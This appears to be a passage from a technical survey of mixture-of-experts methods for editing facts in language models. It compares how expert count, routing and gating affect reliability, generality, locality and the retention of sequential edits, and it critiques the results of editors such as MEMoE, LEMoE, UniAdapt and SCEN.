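An editor has $E$ experts and uses $k$ of them on each input. Each expert stores a certain number of edits, and the editor may add experts as new edits arrive.

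The number of experts varies widely among editors. *UniAdapt* (2024) describes an editor that splits the stored edits evenly among a fixed set of experts. In *Scalable Model Editing via Customized Expert Networks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2024) propose SCEN, which trains a separate expert for every edit.

| Editor and test | Experts available | Active per input | Added per batch of edits | Edits per expert |
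|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMoE, 30 edits at once | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7.5 on average |
| LEMoE, 1,000 edits in five groups | 5 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| MELO, 1,000 edits in ten groups | 10 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 100 |
| UniAdapt, 1,000 edits | 1 to 10 | usually 0 or 1 | 0 | 1,000 to 100 |
| SCEN, 1,000 edits one at a time | 1,000 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each edit trains one expert and $N$ edits are spread evenly over $E$ experts, each expert learns $N/E$ edits. Doubling the number of experts then halves the edits per expert, unless the editor adds experts only as edits arrive, which keeps $N/E$ the same. ELDER is an exception because every edit trains two of the four adapters in a layer, so each adapter learns about half of all the edits. An experiment that "varies the number of experts" usually changes two of $N$, $E$ and $N/E$ at once, as well as the total number of added parameters.

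### Less sharing, but more chances of a false match

The case for more experts is that fewer edits have to share each one. Two tests kept the number of experts fixed and raised the number of edits. One was Wang and Li's test of MEMoE with larger batches, in which generality fell but locality did not. With LEMoE, they report these results for LLaMA2-7B on ZsRE, where their hardware limited them to five experts:

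| Total edits | Edits per expert | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 600 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Crowding more edits into each expert seems to weaken them, on both the original prompts and paraphrases. But the router also has more trouble telling a larger set of edits apart, and neither test separates the two causes. Locality stayed at its maximum throughout.

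The argument against adding experts is that it gives the router more ways to make mistakes. The router can send a paraphrase of an edited question to the wrong expert, which lowers generality, or activate an expert for an unrelated question, which lowers locality.

The earlier calculation for four and 20 experts is a case of a general formula. If each expert independently has a probability $p$ of matching an unrelated prompt, and a single match is enough to open the gate, the chance that the gate opens by mistake is

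$$P(\text{false activation}) = 1-(1-p)^E$$

If each expert independently has a probability $p = 0.001$ of matching an unrelated prompt, the chance that at least one expert activates falsely is 1 per cent for 10 experts, 9.5 per cent for 100 and 63 per cent for 1,000. Keeping that chance at 1 per cent with 1,000 experts would require each expert to match no more than about one unrelated prompt in 100,000.

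The chance that an unrelated prompt matches at least one expert depends heavily on the independence assumption. If every expert matches the same unrelated prompts, the chance stays at 0.1 per cent however many experts there are. If no two experts match the same unrelated prompt, it rises by 0.1 percentage points with each expert and reaches 100 per cent at 1,000. Real experts probably fall between these extremes. Two edits about footballers' positions will tend to match the same unrelated questions about football, so the second adds less risk than the first.

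The formula also requires a gate that can stop every expert from acting on an input. MEMoE has no such gate, so an expert acts on every input regardless of how many there are. Changing the number of experts can only change which one acts and what it has learned.

### MEMoE with one to five experts

Wang and Li varied the number of experts in LLaMA2-7B, using ZsRE edits in batches of 30. At layer 16 with top-1 selection, the results in per cent were:

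| Experts | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | 79.39 | 99.70 |
| 2 | 100.00 | 89.39 | 99.85 |
| 3 | 100.00 | 85.15 | 99.85 |
| 4 | 100.00 | 90.30 | 100.00 |
| 5 | 100.00 | 83.64 | 100.00 |

They conclude that the number of experts doesn't affect reliability or locality, and that generality peaks at four. They explain this by arguing that the best number depends on batch size, and that extra experts interfere with each other when there are few edits. This is a guess, because they did not vary the number of experts and the batch size together.

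The ceiling effect described earlier limits the finding about locality. Many of the scores are consistent with a test set of 330 prompts, and if that is the size, the gap between 99.70 and 100.00 is a single answer. The test rules out large damage from going from one expert to five, but it could easily miss a doubling of a small error rate.

The peak at four experts does not carry over to other layers. These are the generality scores for top-1 selection at every layer where Wang and Li report them, with a dash where they give no result:

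| Layer | 1 expert | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.97 | 77.88 | 76.06 | 76.67 | – |
| 2 | 87.58 | 86.06 | 88.18 | 86.36 | 86.06 |
| 4 | 89.70 | 89.70 | 86.67 | 86.67 | 86.67 |
| 8 | 89.70 | 87.58 | – | 71.11 | 77.58 |
| 12 | 80.91 | 79.39 | 75.45 | 83.33 | 77.58 |
| 16 | 79.39 | 89.39 | 85.15 | 90.30 | 83.64 |
| 20 | 74.82 | 80.61 | 83.94 | 70.30 | 68.48 |

The best number of experts was one at layer 8, three at layer 20, and four at layers 12 and 16. At layer 20, four experts did worse than one. Averaged over the five layers with a full set of results, two experts scored highest (85.0) and five scored lowest (80.5). The number of experts mattered even less when two were active at a time. Over 15 layers, average generality was about 84 with two or three experts available and about 83 with four or five.

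The scores at layer 16 are hard to explain by expert count, since neither crowding nor misrouting would be expected to produce a high score with two experts, a dip with three and another high with four. Chance probably accounts for some of the variation. With 330 paraphrases and a true score of 85 per cent, the standard error is about two points, and training adds further randomness. Wang and Li report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of a ten-point difference would recur in a second run.

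A single expert at layer 4 or layer 8 scored 89.70 (296 of 330 paraphrases). The best setting in the grid, four experts at layer 16, scored 298. Choosing the right layer for one expert, with no routing, therefore did almost as well as choosing both the layer and the number of experts. One reason may be that 30 edits are too few to exceed the capacity of an expert this size. A single expert learned essentially all of them at every layer tested, so extra experts had little to improve. A fairer test of extra experts would use hundreds of edits per batch.

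### LEMoE with one, ten or twenty adapters

In the LEMoE paper's LoRA experiment, Wang and Li tested a wider range, with 1, 10 and 20 adapters at every even-numbered layer of LLaMA2-7B, ranks from 2 to 2,048 and different values of $k$. They again used batches of 30 ZsRE edits, so each adapter had to learn an average of 30, 3 or 1.5 edits. Locality did vary here: at layer 20 with 20 adapters and top-1 selection, it was 0.68 at rank 128, 1.00 at rank 512 and 0.92 at rank 1,024. With five or ten of the 20 adapters active at that layer, it stayed between 0.90 and 1.00.

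Holding the rank at 1,024 makes the effect of the count easier to see. These are the locality scores at the layers from 14 upwards that have a result in every column:

| Layer | 1 adapter | 10 adapters, top-1 | 20 adapters, top-1 | 20 adapters, top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
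| 26 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Locality fell when there were many adapters and only one was active, but not when half of them were active. The loss of locality therefore depends on how many adapters are active for each input, not only on how many are available.

The middle columns are more puzzling, because 20 adapters did better than ten at five of the six layers. They should do worse if top-1 selection does harm because each adapter learns from too few edits. LoRA's initialization may explain this. The matrix $B$ begins at zero, so an adapter that receives no edits adds nothing. If 30 edits were assigned at random, about four of 20 adapters would stay empty on average, while with ten adapters the average would be less than one. An unrelated question sent to an empty adapter gets the original model's answer,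 so the empty adapters could act as an accidental scope gate. Wang and Li don't report how many adapters stayed unused, which would be easy to check.

Ten adapters of rank 1,024 also hold ten times as many parameters as one, so the table above mixes the effect of the count with that of size. Other rows of the same experiment allow a fairer comparison. Ten adapters of rank 128 have a combined rank of 1,280, close to that of one adapter of rank 1,024. The locality scores at the five layers from 18 upwards that have all three results were:

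| Layer | One adapter, rank 1,024 | Ten of rank 128, top-1 | Ten of rank 128, all active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 22 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Splitting one adapter into ten and using only the best match lowered locality at all five layers, even though the total size was similar. Reliability fell too, from 0.70 to 0.23 at layer 30. Keeping all ten active restored nearly all the locality, which makes sense mathematically. If $g_i$ is the share of adapter $i$, the combined correction is

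$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} g_i B_iA_i = [\,g_1B_1\ \cdots\ g_{10}B_{10}\,]\begin{bmatrix}A_1\\ \vdots\\ A_{10}\end{bmatrix}$$

This is a single adapter of rank 1,280 with blocks that the router scales up or down, so it should behave much like the single adapter in the first column.

By contrast, going from ten adapters to 20 at the same total size raised average locality. With top-1 selection at layers 16, 18, 20, 26 and 28, it was 0.88 for ten adapters of rank 1,024 and 0.94 for 20 of rank 512. But the active adapter was also half as large, which may limit how much harm it can do.

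The small batches limit all these comparisons. If each run used 30 outside prompts, a drop in locality from 1.00 to 0.93 amounts to only about two prompts. Wang and Li report no repeated runs here either.

The table also omits every run with reliability or generality below 0.1 or locality below 0.5. The locality cutoff is a serious problem for comparing locality because it removes the worst cases. At rank 1,024, the results for ten adapters with top-1 selection are missing at layers 22 and 30, and those for 20 adapters are missing at layer 24. The single adapter and the top-10 runs have results at all three layers. The filter therefore probably makes many adapters with top-1 selection look better than they were.

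Wang and Li report that their best setting was ten adapters of rank 2,048 at layer 30, all active, with a reliability of 0.77 and a generality of 0.73. A single adapter of the same rank at the same layer scored 0.73 on both, so the reliability scores differ by one edit in 30. Neither setting changed any answers outside the scope of the edits. The ten adapters hold about 309 million parameters for each feed-forward matrix they adapt, nearly seven times as many as the frozen matrix.

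### Many keys, few experts

UniAdapt separates two things that MEMoE and LEMoE tie together: how many experts hold the edits, and how many stored examples the router can compare an input with. It keeps a sentence embedding (a vector that represents the meaning of the whole question) for each edit, and divides these embeddings into $E$ equal groups called shards, one for each expert. The score of shard $S_k$ for an input $x$ is

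$$\alpha_k=\max_{x_e\in S_k}\text{sim}(x,x_e)-\epsilon$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the similarity between the input and a stored edit, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. An expert can change the layer's output only if its shard's score is above zero, so if every score is zero or less, the original output is unchanged.

*UniAdapt* tested one to ten experts with 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA2-7B. Locality did not change with the number of experts, which the paper says is expected because only relevant inputs reach them. Reliability stayed above 0.95, and generality varied, peaking at four experts.

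The gate opens if the closest stored edit is similar enough to the input. Dividing the edits into two shards or ten doesn't change which one is closest, so the gate opens for the same inputs whatever the number of experts. The count can affect locality only through what an expert does once the gate has wrongly opened. The flat line therefore follows almost directly from the equation and doesn't show that expert count is harmless in editors with a different gate.

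For an editor like this, the false-activation formula should use the number of stored edits instead of the number of experts. *UniAdapt* also reports locality on ZsRE of 1.00 after 1,000 edits, 0.99 after 2,000 and 3,000, and 0.98 after 6,000. The formula would reproduce all four figures if each stored edit had a false match rate of about 3.4 in a million, and if false matches were independent and always changed the answer. Many other curves would also fit four rounded numbers so close together, so this shows only that the formula is compatible with the data.

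Locality dropped more clearly on CounterFact, whose outside prompts are closer to the edits. When the number of edits rose from one to 1,000, locality fell from 0.98 to 0.94 on LLaMA2-7B and from 0.98 to 0.91 on GPT2-XL. The paper's tests varied the number of experts only on ZsRE, where locality was already at its ceiling.

The threshold had a much larger effect than the number of experts. Raising $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased locality sharply and barely changed reliability or generality. ZsRE's paraphrases are often so close to the originals ("while playing football" against "during the football match") that they pass even a strict threshold. With more varied paraphrases, a stricter threshold would probably exclude some and reduce generality.

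*UniAdapt* suggests that generality declined beyond four experts because routing to the right one became harder. It is doubtful that this fully explains the decline. Suppose that for some paraphrases the closest stored edit is the wrong one, and that edits are assigned to shards at random. For $E$ experts, the wrong edit then belongs to a different expert with probability $1-1/E$, which is 50 per cent for two experts, 75 per cent for four and 90 per cent for ten. Going from four experts to ten therefore increases misrouting by only a fifth, while the number of edits per expert falls from 250 to 100, which should help.

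The same paper also varied $k$ from one to five with five experts available. Locality did not change, but reliability and generality fell steadily as $k$ rose. UniAdapt gives each active expert a weight of 1, so a second expert adds its full output to the first's. In MEMoE and LEMoE, the active experts' weights sum to at most 1. This difference may be why activating more experts hurt the edits in UniAdapt but often helped them in LEMoE's LoRA experiment.

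### One expert for every edit

SCEN takes the number of experts to its limit. For each edit, Yao and colleagues train a new copy of the second feed-forward matrix in one layer, so no two edits share any trained weights. They then train an indexing neuron, a single row of weights $w_t$ that recognises the edit. With $z$ as the hidden state of the question's last token and $W_{up}$ as the layer's first matrix, its output is

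$$a_t=\sigma(w_t\,W_{up}\,z)$$

where the sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. (The formula leaves out the layer's activation function.) If the highest output among all the neurons exceeds a threshold $\theta$, that neuron's expert replaces the original matrix. Otherwise the original stays in place. This is a maximum rule with a scope gate, exactly the arrangement that the false-activation formula describes.

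The experts take up a lot of storage. One copy of the matrix in LLaMA2-7B holds about 45 million numbers, so 200 edits need about nine billion, more than the model itself, and 1,000 edits need 45 billion. Yao and colleagues nevertheless call the experts lightweight. They keep the experts in a database and load one only when its neuron fires.

Their locality test is harder than the usual one for ZsRE. They first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 ZsRE questions and tested it on 10,000 others. They drew the edits from the questions it got wrong and the outside questions from those it got right. Both groups therefore have the same style, so a router cannot separate them by distinguishing templated questions from search queries. Because the model answered every outside question correctly before editing, its accuracy on them afterward equals the share of correct answers it kept.

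After 200 edits, the seven-billion-parameter model kept 83.3 per cent of its answers to questions outside the scope of the edits. The edits themselves held very well, with a reliability of 100 and a generality of 90.0. Using one expert per edit therefore prevented interference between edits but did not fully protect the answers outside their scope. Perplexity on ordinary web text was 4.82, close to the 4.79 of GRACE and SERAC, which suggests that the experts rarely did harm on text unlike the edits.

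GRACE kept 99.9 per cent of the outside answers in the same test, so it was possible to tell the questions apart. Its generality was only 38.2, because its gate rarely opened for paraphrases. Even 1,000 stored edits do little harm if each has a very small chance of a false match, and GRACE still kept 99.9 per cent of the outside answers after that many.

SCEN's results for 200 and 1,000 edits allow a test of the independence assumption. If 16.7 per cent of outside questions lose their right answer with 200 experts, and every false activation causes such a loss, then 1,000 independent experts should leave only about 40 per cent of the answers intact ($0.833^5$).

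| Model | Locality, 200 experts | Predicted for 1,000 experts | Measured with 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 83.3 | 40.1 | 83.8 |
| Llama2-13B | 83.5 | 40.6 | 70.2 |

Both models lost far less specificity than they would have if each expert misfired independently. Adding 800 experts to the smaller model did no measurable harm. Unrelated questions that triggered one neuron probably tended to trigger others too, so new experts mostly fired on questions that earlier ones had already affected. Training may also have made later neurons more selective, because Yao and colleagues train each neuron not to activate on any earlier edit. The thousandth neuron is trained on 999 such examples and the first on none. They don't say whether they used the same threshold for both numbers of edits, and a stricter one for 1,000 edits would also improve specificity. The larger model still lost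 another 13 points, so adding experts can reduce specificity.

When Yao and colleagues trained each neuron only to respond to its own edit, locality after 200 edits was 73.7. Also training it not to respond to earlier edits raised locality to 82.1, and adding a penalty that kept a margin between the two responses raised it to 83.3. They did not train the neurons on unrelated questions, though doing so might have helped more.

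They also tested whether several edits could share an expert and its neuron. The number of edits stayed at 200:

| Edits per expert | Experts | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 86.5 | 72.7 | 81.7 |
| 4 | 50 | 53.0 | 43.7 | 84.7 |

Cutting the number of experts by three quarters, to 50, hardly changed locality but lost almost half the edits. If each expert had a fixed chance of a false match, locality should have risen to about 95. It did not, presumably because a neuron that has to recognise four questions responds to a wider range of inputs than one that has to recognise a single question. False activations seem to depend on how much of the input space the gate covers, which depends more on the stored edits than on how many experts hold them.

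Yao and colleagues attribute the loss of reliability to the neurons, since one neuron cannot represent several unrelated questions. This is more plausible than a lack of capacity in the experts, because a matrix with 45 million weights can surely store four answers. In UniAdapt, 100 or more edits shared an expert while reliability stayed above 0.95. This was possible because UniAdapt kept a separate embedding, or key, for each edit. Having a separate key for each edit appears to matter more than having a separate expert, and a key is thousands of times smaller.

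T-Patcher, an older editor, adds a neuron for every wrong token instead of every edit. In Yao and colleagues' test, it left only 62.9 per cent of outside answers unchanged after 200 edits to the smaller model. They attribute this partly to the number of added parameters, but T-Patcher also trains its neurons differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of neurons. Chen and colleagues' LiveEdit had 1,000 experts and changed few outside answers. With one expert per edit, specificity can be good or poor, depending on the gate.

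### Up to 64 adapters, measured on tasks

The most recent of these tests of adapter count looks at learning tasks instead of single facts. In *Parameter-Efficient Routed Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) added small adapters to OLMoE and Mixtral, two language models that already have their own experts and routers. Their method, PERFT, places the adapters beside each layer's existing experts and usually gives them a separate router. They trained the models with it on commonsense and arithmetic questions and measured accuracy on 14 benchmarks of the same two kinds.

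Without a router, a single always-active adapter beat several always-active adapters whose outputs the model added up, and the gap widened as the number of adapters grew. With a router, several adapters worked better even when all of them were active, so the router's weighting helped, not just its selection of adapters. The total number of adapters mattered more than the share that was active.

With 64 adapters on OLMoE, reusing the model's original router worked better than training a new one. The original router had already learned a way to divide inputs during pretraining, while a new router must learn to divide them among 64 adapters from the fine-tuning data alone. At about 2.1 million active trained parameters, average accuracy was 56.5 per cent with two adapters and a new router, and 59.4 per cent with 64 adapters and the original router. The 64-adapter setup had far more parameters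 in total, since only eight of its adapters were active for any token.

On Mixtral, making more adapters available did not raise the average score. With two adapters active in each case, the average was 85.4 per cent when two were available and 85.1 when eight were. An earlier version of the paper by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) gives separate averages by task type, and eight adapters scored slightly lower than two on both commonsense (85.7 against 86.2) and arithmetic (68.1 against 69.0).

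These benchmarks test the skills the adapters were trained to improve, not retention. Neither version compares the model's other answers before and after training, so accuracy could rise on all 14 benchmarks while unrelated answers changed. PERFT also has no scope gate, so at least one adapter acts on every token, including in inputs unrelated to commonsense or arithmetic. That is reasonable for improving a general skill, but a targeted edit has to leave the model's answers to unrelated inputs unchanged.

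## Keeping earlier edits when new ones arrive

After an editor changes an answer, later edits should preserve the new answer. Locality scores don't measure this because they cover only prompts that no edit was meant to affect.

### Lost edits behind a high locality score

Wang and Li gave MEMoE 1,000 ZsRE edits in a single batch and, in a separate test, 1,000 edits in 100 groups of ten. These are the results for LLaMA2-7B, in per cent:

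| 1,000 edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one batch | 99.30 | 75.70 | 100.0 |
| In sequence | 69.50 | 42.63 | 99.70 |

About 300 more edits failed in the sequential test, while locality fell by only 0.3 points. A lack of capacity can't explain the failures, since the same editor retained nearly all the edits when it learned them together. Wang and Li found that early edits were more likely to fail, which suggests catastrophic forgetting.

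Locality tests measure whether editing changes a model's answers to unrelated questions, such as who played Donna in a television series. They don't measure whether the model retains an earlier edit, such as Barbara Legrand being a defender, after another 990 edits. In one test in the LEMoE paper, with the experts in the first layer of LLaMA2-7B, locality was 1.00 after 1,000 edits, but reliability was 0.28 and generality 0.14.

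Conversely, a method can keep most of its edits but change almost everything else. In the same paper, this happened with FT-EWC, a form of fine-tuning that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier training. After 1,000 sequential edits, it had a reliability of 0.76 and a generality of 0.69, but a locality of 0.08.

### Where the earlier edits go

A low reliability score at the end of a sequence could mean that the editor lost its edits or never learned them. To find out which, Wang and Li tested a MEMoE-style editor with four experts and top-1 selection on 100 steps of ten edits each. They tested each group immediately after training on it and again at the end.

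The editor learned nearly every edit at first, with immediate reliability below 100 per cent at only one of the 100 steps. By the end, average reliability had fallen to about 60 per cent, and reliability on some of the earliest groups was close to zero.

They also recorded which expert processed each edited question during training and which processed it during testing. When the editor learned all 1,000 edits in one batch, most questions went back to the same expert. After sequential editing, many went to a different one, and the experts showed little specialisation.

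An edit can therefore be lost if later training overwrites the expert that holds it, or if the router starts sending the question to a different expert. MEMoE is exposed to both risks. Its load-balancing loss spreads each group of edits over the four experts, so most steps probably retrain all of them, and every step retrains the router.

In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) call these two problems expert drift and router drift, and measure each separately. They trained LoRA experts in an image-and-text model on eight tasks in sequence, saving the router and experts after each task. On test questions from the first task, the later routers' choice of experts moved further from the original as training went on. They then froze each later set of experts and trained a new router for it on the first task's data. Accuracy on the first task still didn't return to its original level, so the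 experts had also lost part of what they had learned. These tasks are whole skills, and the balance between the two problems may differ for single facts. Wang and Li did not run the equivalent test on edits.

The order of the edits matters too. Wang and Li shuffled the same edits 100 times and made them in ten steps each time. Reliability varied by more than 20 points with 1,000 edits, and ranged from about 30 to 90 per cent with 100 edits. A ten-point difference between two editors therefore means little if researchers tested each in only one order.

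In the best orders, similar edits were in the same group and dissimilar edits were in different groups, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. One passage of the paper mistakenly states the reverse. A plausible reason is that a router can easily tell a group of questions about footballers' positions from a group about mother tongues. If every group contains some of each, training on a new group is more likely to change the routing of similar questions from earlier groups.

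### A new expert for every group

LEMoE addresses each of the three problems. It works as follows:

1. K-means clustering sorts the edits by meaning, so that each group contains similar questions.
2. For each group, LEMoE adds a new expert and a key, a trainable vector that represents the expert in the router. It freezes all earlier experts and their keys.
3. The router turns the question's averaged embedding $\bar{x}$ into a vector $v = W^{up}\,\text{SiLU}(W^{down}\bar{x})$ with a small projection network, and selects the expert whose key matches $v$ best. It makes the same calculation in training and in testing.
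4. Training on the current group changes only the new expert, its key and the projection network.

These are the results for LLaMA2-7B after 1,000 ZsRE edits. MEMIT received all the edits at once, so its row does not test retention.

| Editor | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEMoE | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| MEMoE | 0.70 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 0.97 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| FT-EWC | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
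| MEMIT | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

On Mistral-7B, LEMoE's reliability was 0.75 and its generality 0.48, compared with 0.70 and 0.41 for MEMoE. With 3,000 edits on LLaMA2-7B, LEMoE's reliability fell to 0.70 and its generality to 0.48.

These tests were much easier on earlier edits than the diagnosis was. Because of the five-expert limit, LEMoE made all its edits in five groups, so an edit in the first group went through four further rounds of training, compared with 99 in the diagnosis. MEMoE's scores in the table match, after rounding, those in the MEMoE paper for 100 groups of ten edits. If Wang and Li reused those results, the table compares LEMoE after five rounds of training with MEMoE after 100, which may explain part of LEMoE's lead.

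Storage is another constraint. Each expert has its own version of two feed-forward matrices, which contain about 90 million parameters in LLaMA2-7B. Five experts need about 450 million parameters, and 100 would need nine billion, more than the model itself. Wang and Li acknowledge that the storage needed would become significant with hundreds of groups or tens of thousands of edits, and suggest merging or pruning similar experts.

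Clustering also requires having all the edits before training begins, which is rarely possible when corrections arrive over months. If they are all available, training MEMoE on them in one batch gives much better results. When edits arrive gradually, an engineer could store the questions and answers, which take up almost no space, and periodically train a new set of experts on all of them. This would take more computation, but it is an obvious baseline that Wang and Li don't include.

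### What a trainable router can undo

A frozen expert always gives the same output for the same input, but its edit is still lost if the question no longer reaches that expert.

In LEMoE, the keys stay fixed but the projection network keeps changing. Suppose two experts have the keys $k_1=(1,0)$ and $k_2=(0,1)$, and the projection maps a question from an earlier edit to $v=(0.9,\,0.3)$. The scores are 0.9 and 0.3, so the question goes to the first expert, which holds its edit. If a later round of training changes the projection so that the same question maps to $(0.5,\,0.6)$, it goes to the second expert instead, and the edit no longer works even though the experts and their keys have not changed.

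LEMoE's training loss does nothing to prevent this, because it covers only the current group of edits $\mathcal{B}_t$:

$$L_t=-\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{B}_t}\log P(y\mid x)$$

Sending an old question to the wrong expert doesn't raise this loss. The first expert's key also has no effect on the loss while that expert is the only one, because the softmax gives it a share of exactly 1 whatever the key is. LEMoE then freezes the key at essentially its starting value. Wang and Li accept that earlier questions may reach later experts, and rely on clustering to make this less common.

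Their ablation test, again with 1,000 edits to LLaMA2-7B, gives an idea of how much each part contributes. Locality was 1.00 for every version.

| Version | Reliability | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| MEMoE, with no freezing | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Frozen experts with a simple one-layer router | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Frozen experts with MEMoE's router | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| LEMoE without clustering | 0.78 | 0.55 |
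| Full LEMoE | 0.82 | 0.59 |

Adding a frozen expert for each group while keeping MEMoE's router raised reliability by only 2 points and generality by 5. Replacing that router with LEMoE's raised reliability by another 10 points and generality by another 11, and clustering accounts for about 4 points of each score. The full version scored 0.80 for reliability and 0.60 for generality in the main comparison, so differences of one or two points may be chance. If MEMoE's row does come from the harder 100-step test, freezing contributed even less than the table suggests.

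Some of LEMoE's mistakes also look like routing errors. After an edit changed Petteri Nummelin's sports team to the "Columbus Blue Bombers", the model answered the original question with "Cleveland Monsters" but gave the new answer to a paraphrase. An expert probably still held the edit, but the router sent only the paraphrase to it. Wang and Li suggest that the model may get such answers right by accident, because there are relatively few sports teams. That seems unlikely here, because the ice hockey team in Columbus is called the Blue Jackets, and a model would hardly produce "Blue Bombers" without having learned it.

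Research on learning whole tasks in sequence offers several ways to stabilize routing. *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (2024) concludes that router training must stop at some point after the experts have converged, because otherwise the router's outputs for different experts become so similar that the experts lose their separate roles. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) points out that adding experts also causes routing drift, and that most existing methods do little about it. Its method, StaR-MoE, preserves the routing of old classes while the model learns new ones.

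Xie and colleagues restrict how the router's weights can change. SAME keeps a running summary of past inputs, their covariance matrix, and uses it to find directions $V_\perp$ in which those inputs hardly vary. It projects part of each router update $\Delta W$ onto these directions, so that for an old input $x_{old}$

$$\Delta W\,V_\perp V_\perp^{\top}x_{old}\approx 0$$

When SAME updates the router in directions where past inputs vary little, it hardly affects how those inputs are routed, and it doesn't need to store them. But SAME also makes scaled updates in directions where past inputs do vary, so some router drift is still possible.

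None of these three papers tests targeted edits. Edits are usually short enough to store, so an editor could also train the router on questions from earlier edits and penalise it for sending any of them to a different expert.

### One fact revised many times

A model should drop an earlier edit when a newer one replaces it. For example, the answer to "Which team is the NBA champion this year?" changes almost every season, and the model should give only the latest one. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a test for this in *Serial Lifelong Editing via Mixture of Knowledge Experts*. They used GPT-4o to write alternative answers to questions from ZsRE and from Wiki-CF, a set of counterfactual questions about popular Wikipedia subjects. After removing unsuitable answers by hand, they had eight for each question. They edited LLaMA2-7B one answer at a time and scored it only on the last answer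 to each question.

GRACE almost completely fails this test. Its rule for conflicting edits sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. The same question always produces the same key, so both radii shrink to zero and the gate can't open. This would explain its reliability of 0.01 and locality of 1.00, since the original model would be answering every question.

WISE can store successive answers to a question in separate side memories, all of which may score highly when a user asks the question again. The model uses the memory with the highest score, so it may give an old answer.

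Cheng and colleagues try to put each revision in the expert that already holds the fact, so that it overwrites the old answer. For each expert $i$, their activation-guided routing compares the expert's activation on the edited question $x_e$ with its activation on an unrelated question $x_o$:

$$S_i=\frac{\text{Act}_i(x_e)-\text{Act}_i(x_o)}{\text{Act}_i(x_e)}$$

Activations of 10 and 3 give a score of 0.7, while activations of 10 and 8 give 0.2. When the highest score is above 0.35, the editor treats the fact as previously seen and sends the revision to the expert with that score. Otherwise, it treats the fact as new and picks one of its three experts at random.

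The editor then trains the chosen expert and a separate router, which learns to predict the expert from the question. An additional memory loss uses up to 50 stored edits. If a stored question $x_m$ belongs to expert $j$, the loss penalises the current expert $i$ for responding to it too strongly:

$$L_{mem}=\max\big(0,\ \gamma-[\Delta_j(x_m)-\Delta_i(x_m)]\big)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the outputs of expert $i$ and the original layer, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the right expert's response should be stronger. At inference, the original layer handles the question if no expert responds strongly enough. Otherwise, the router picks the expert.

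These are the results on ZsRE, with reliability first and generality second. Locality was between 0.97 and 1.00 in every case.

| Editor | 1,000 facts, one edit each | 125 facts, eight edits each | 2,000 facts, one edit each | 250 facts, eight edits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| WISE-Retrieve | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.59 |
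| WISE-Merge | 0.77 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.50 |
| Activation-guided routing | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.66 |

Activation-guided routing handled repeated revisions about as well as separate facts, while WISE did clearly worse. But repeated revisions should be much easier, since they leave only 125 answers to keep instead of 1,000. The reliability of activation-guided routing seems to depend on the number of updates. It was about 0.84 after 1,000 updates and 0.75 after 2,000, however many facts they covered. This is probably because the editor doesn't freeze its experts, so every update can damage other facts in the same expert, even when it only revises an existing fact.

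Cheng and colleagues also tested other ways of assigning edits to experts, using the 125 facts with eight edits each:

| Assignment during training | Reliability | Generality | Questions sent to the right expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert in turn | 0.84 | 0.70 | 85% |
| Random | 0.88 | 0.72 | 89% |
| Activation-guided | 0.90 | 0.81 | 94% |
| Activation-guided, with memory loss | 0.95 | 0.85 | 98% |

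The last row is higher than the result in the main comparison because it apparently uses the activations as well as the trained router at inference. In the main comparison, Cheng and colleagues used only the router, which they considered fairer to the other editors.

Random assignment reached a reliability of 0.88, only two points below activation-guided assignment, a difference of two or three questions out of 125. Overwriting older answers may not be essential, because a trained router can learn which expert holds the latest answer even if older ones remain in other experts. Activation-guided assignment helped more with paraphrases, raising the score from 0.72 to 0.81.

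Some of these scores may be too high. Cheng and colleagues report that wrong answers often have an incorrect first word followed by a correct ending, such as "illes Aulenti" for the architect Gae Aulenti. This pattern is typical of teacher forcing.

The method is also hard to scale. Each expert can change only a random share of the layer's weights, and performance was best when the number of experts multiplied by that share was about 1. Keeping the product near 1 while adding experts leaves each expert with fewer trainable weights. Cheng and colleagues add that the activation scores become less distinct as the number of edited facts grows, which leads to more routing errors.

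### Edits that can be withdrawn

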